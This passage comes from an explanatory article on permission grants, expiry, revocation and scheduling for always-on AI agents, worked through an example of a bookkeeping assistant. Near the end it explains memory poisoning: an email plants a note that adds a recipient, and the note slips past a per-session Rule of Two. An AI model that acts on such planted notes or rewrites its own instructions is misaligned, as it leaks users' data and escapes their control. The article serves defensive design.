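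| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the assistant act for Ben? | Yes |
| Is the recipient on the approved list? | Yes, it is Alice's address |
| Has anyone altered the job? | No |
| Did the recipient come from a trusted source? | Yes, from Ben's address book |

Alice, now an employee of the supplier, receives details of invoices from its competitors. No attacker was involved, and the assistant made no mistake. A token that allows mail only to Alice would not have prevented this, because she is still the recipient. Ben's approval would have been correct for a single summary in January. It became wrong only because the job kept sending summaries after Alice joined the supplier.

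Ben could instead give the permission to a role, "whoever keeps my accounts", and have the system check a record of who holds that role before each run. Correcting the record once would then redirect every later summary. But the record would become a new target, because anyone able to edit it could choose who receives the summaries. In a small business, it would also go out of date unless Ben updated it.

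### Between the check and the use

Circumstances can also change within a single run. If Ben withdraws the permission at 7:01 while the summary is waiting in a queue, the system's earlier check is out of date by the time the message is sent. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

One defence ties the approval to exactly what the user saw. If the user chooses "always allow" for a command in a scheduled job, OpenClaw creates a standing grant for that agent, job, command text, folder and set of environment variables. If any of these differs by a single byte, the grant no longer applies and OpenClaw asks again. Before running an approved script, OpenClaw also tries to check that the file has not changed. Teaching slides from UT Austin state the more general principle that an approval should cover one exact effect for a short time, and that the system should reject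 it if someone alters or reuses it.

Exact matching protects Ben if the command changes, but it doesn't account for changes in circumstances. The command that writes to Alice will still match the morning after she leaves, because its text is the same.

These checks still leave a small gap. Once OpenClaw has accepted a grant for one start of a command, a revocation may come too late to stop that start. OpenClaw may also refuse to withdraw a permission while a scheduled command is starting, leaving the old policy in force until the owner tries again. For some tools used through OpenAI's Codex, revoking a saved permission takes effect only in a new session, so the user may have to restart the agent.

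Delays widen the gap. If a computer is asleep when a scheduled task is due, Anthropic's desktop app runs the task once when the computer wakes, provided the missed time was within the last seven days. A task set for 9 a.m. may therefore run at 11 p.m. Anthropic suggests writing a time limit into the prompt, but this relies on the model to enforce it. If Ben's grant is limited to mornings, the component that sends the mail should check the time.

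### Expiry and revocation

An expiry date limits how long a forgotten grant can do harm. Repeating tasks in an open Claude Code session expire after seven days, which Anthropic says limits how long a forgotten loop can run. OpenClaw's standing grants last until someone revokes them, unless the owner sets an expiry period. A new period applies only to later grants, so someone has to revoke existing ones by hand.

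Suppose Ben's grant expires every 30 days and Alice is equally likely to leave on any of them. The outdated grant then lasts 15 days on average, long enough for about 15 summaries. Weekly expiry would cut this to three or four summaries, but Ben would have to renew the grant 52 times a year instead of 12. Frequent renewals can cause approval fatigue, and if Ben renews without checking, the outdated grant stays active. According to the Frontier Model Forum, revoking permissions immediately after each task would be safer, but recurring work, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day, is a main attraction of agents.

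Expiry can also depend on events. A cloud task in Claude Code that loses its connection to GitHub skips its runs, and after 72 hours Anthropic turns it off until the user turns it back on. In OpenClaw, a material change to a job cancels its standing grants, even if the owner then restores the old version. If Ben replaced Alice's address, the assistant would have to ask before running the new command. Pausing a job doesn't cancel its grants.

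To revoke access, users need to know what they have granted. OpenClaw shows each standing grant with its job, exact command, number of uses and expiry, next to a button that revokes it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a page where users can review, pause or delete scheduled tasks. Stopping a schedule does not by itself remove access. If Ben deletes the morning job but leaves the assistant signed in to the supplier's site, another job could still use the login.

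What revocation can achieve also depends on how far the work has gone. Zhou and Zhang distinguish several stages, which for Ben's assistant would look like this:

| Stage | What revoking the permission does |
|---|---|
| The assistant has not yet read the mail | Prevents the reading |
| The assistant has read and stored the mail | Prevents further reading; the stored copy needs separate controls |
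| The assistant has submitted an order | Nothing by itself; the supplier has to cancel |
| Alice has received the summary | Nothing |

When agents pass rights to each other, an agent may receive access by more than one route. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that revokes one link in a chain of delegation but keeps a shared agent's access while another valid route remains. If Ben and a colleague had both authorised the same helper, Ben's revocation would end only his own authorisation. That respects the colleague's decision, but Ben might wrongly believe the helper had lost its access.

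### Two helpers and a lost answer

Some limits apply to a whole job, so checking each agent's permission separately cannot enforce them. In Zhou and Zhang's work, two helper agents were each allowed to buy one item, and together they bought two, exceeding the job's limit of one.

With the shared record described earlier, a purchase may go ahead only if

completed + reserved + requested ≤ limit

Suppose Ben's limit is one box of paper. Helper A asks for one box, which is within the limit, so the system reserves it for A. When helper B also asks for one, the system refuses because the reserved box and B's request would total two. Combining the check and the reservation in one indivisible step is called atomic reservation.

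A lost answer creates a harder problem, which Zhou and Zhang illustrate with a second case:

1. The agent sends a purchase request under version 1 of the user's grant.
2. No answer arrives before the time limit.
3. The user revokes the grant.
4. The agent tries to send the request again, and the system blocks it because the grant is no longer valid.

Blocking the retry prevents a second purchase under that grant, but it doesn't show whether the first went through.

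Using the same identifier for every attempt at a purchase lets a shop that supports it recognise a repeat and charge only once. Recording the grant version shows which authorisation each request relied on and whether it was still valid. Neither record shows what happened to the first request, so someone still has to ask the shop or find its confirmation.

Until the answer comes, the system has to decide whether to keep the reservation. If it releases the reserved box, helper B may buy another and Ben may end up with two. If it holds the reservation forever, Ben may never get any paper. Zhou and Zhang propose linking pending requests, grants and reservations in one shared record and updating it as services report back. How well this works depends on whether the service can cancel a request, recognise a duplicate or report an outcome. Some services can do only one of these.

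These methods are standard in distributed systems, where a program that retries normally sends the same request again. An agent may instead make a new plan after a timeout, such as ordering two half-size boxes, trying another shop or emailing the supplier. The new request has a different identifier, so no shop recognises it as a repeat. The reservation could still block the second order, but only if every tool that can place an order checks the shared record. A mail tool probably doesn't, because it handles an order like any other message.

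Zhou and Zhang add that compensating actions also have limits. A refund can make up for an extra box of paper, but no comparable action can make up for sending a confidential summary to the wrong person.

Scheduling involves a simpler version of the same choice. If the computer crashes while Ben's job is running, restarting the job may send Alice a second summary, while leaving it alone may mean she gets none. Nous Research makes Hermes, another always-on agent, and its *Cron Internals* describes a rule that each occurrence of a repeating job runs at most once. The scheduler moves the job's next start time forward before the job begins, so a crash can't make the same occurrence run again after every restart. It logs the reason for any occurrence it skips. This rule suits orders and payments, where a repeated run does more harm than a missed one.

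### What one run leaves for the next

Ben's assistant keeps notes on the invoices it has filed and the prices it has seen. Without these notes, it would file the same invoices every morning. The notes also let what it reads on Monday influence what it does on Tuesday, even if each run starts with an empty context.

Suppose an email on Monday leads the assistant to save a note that Bob should also receive the summary. Nothing blocks this, because the assistant has permission to write notes. On Tuesday it reads the note, which looks like its own record, and copies Bob in. The Frontier Model Forum calls this memory poisoning and warns that an agent may act on a false premise long after the original source has disappeared. This can lead to flawed decisions, leaked data and other harmful actions.

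Memory can also defeat a rule that applies to one session at a time, such as Meta's Rule of Two. On Monday, an agent could read strangers' mail in a session that cannot send anything, and save a note to memory. On Tuesday, it could read that note in a session that can send mail but has no access to mail from strangers. Both sessions would comply with the rule, but the note would carry the strangers' influence into the second.

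Standing instructions have an even stronger effect because the agent treats them as orders. OpenClaw's *Standing orders* tells users how to give the agent "permanent operating authority" by describing a recurring job in AGENTS.md, which OpenClaw loads at the start of every session along with a memory file and several others. Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* argues that an agent with continuous authority resembles a trustee more than an ordinary legal agent who waits for instructions.

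These files do not enforce anything. One of OpenClaw's sample orders forbids sending reports to outsiders, but the order is only text given to the model, and the mail tool may still accept any address. Another sample requires the owner to review social media posts for the first 30 days, after which the agent has standing approval whether or not the posts were good. It would be safer to require the owner to confirm the change after looking at the posts.

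Three defences address different parts of the problem:

- **Protected configuration.** The agent should not be able to rewrite its own instructions or permissions. In OpenClaw, a running job can change the private notes attached to it but not those of other jobs. Anthropic requires the user's approval each time a local task changes its own schedule or prompt. The task's prompt also sits in an ordinary file, however, and edits to it take effect at the next run. A sandbox or file permission has to protect that file, or another program could change the prompt without going through the approval.
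- **Review of memory writes.** The system can show Ben each new note with the email or page it came from. Ben won't read every note carefully, so a fixed format helps. If the assistant may save only invoice numbers and prices, it has nowhere to record a new recipient. A false price could still get in.
- **Fresh approval for new schedules.** When an agent creates a job after reading outside content, the user should see what will run, how often and until when. OpenClaw's cap on the job's tools limits each run, but a person still has to decide whether the job should repeat.

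The same defences also help against errors. An assistant can misread an invoice, save the wrong amount and repeat it for weeks. The Muse case also counts as an error, since the employees complained about access they had not meant to give, not about an intruder. Correcting the note or setting may be enough after an error, but after an attack Ben would also have to check every job, note and instruction file the assistant could have written to since reading the email, because deleting the email does not remove them.
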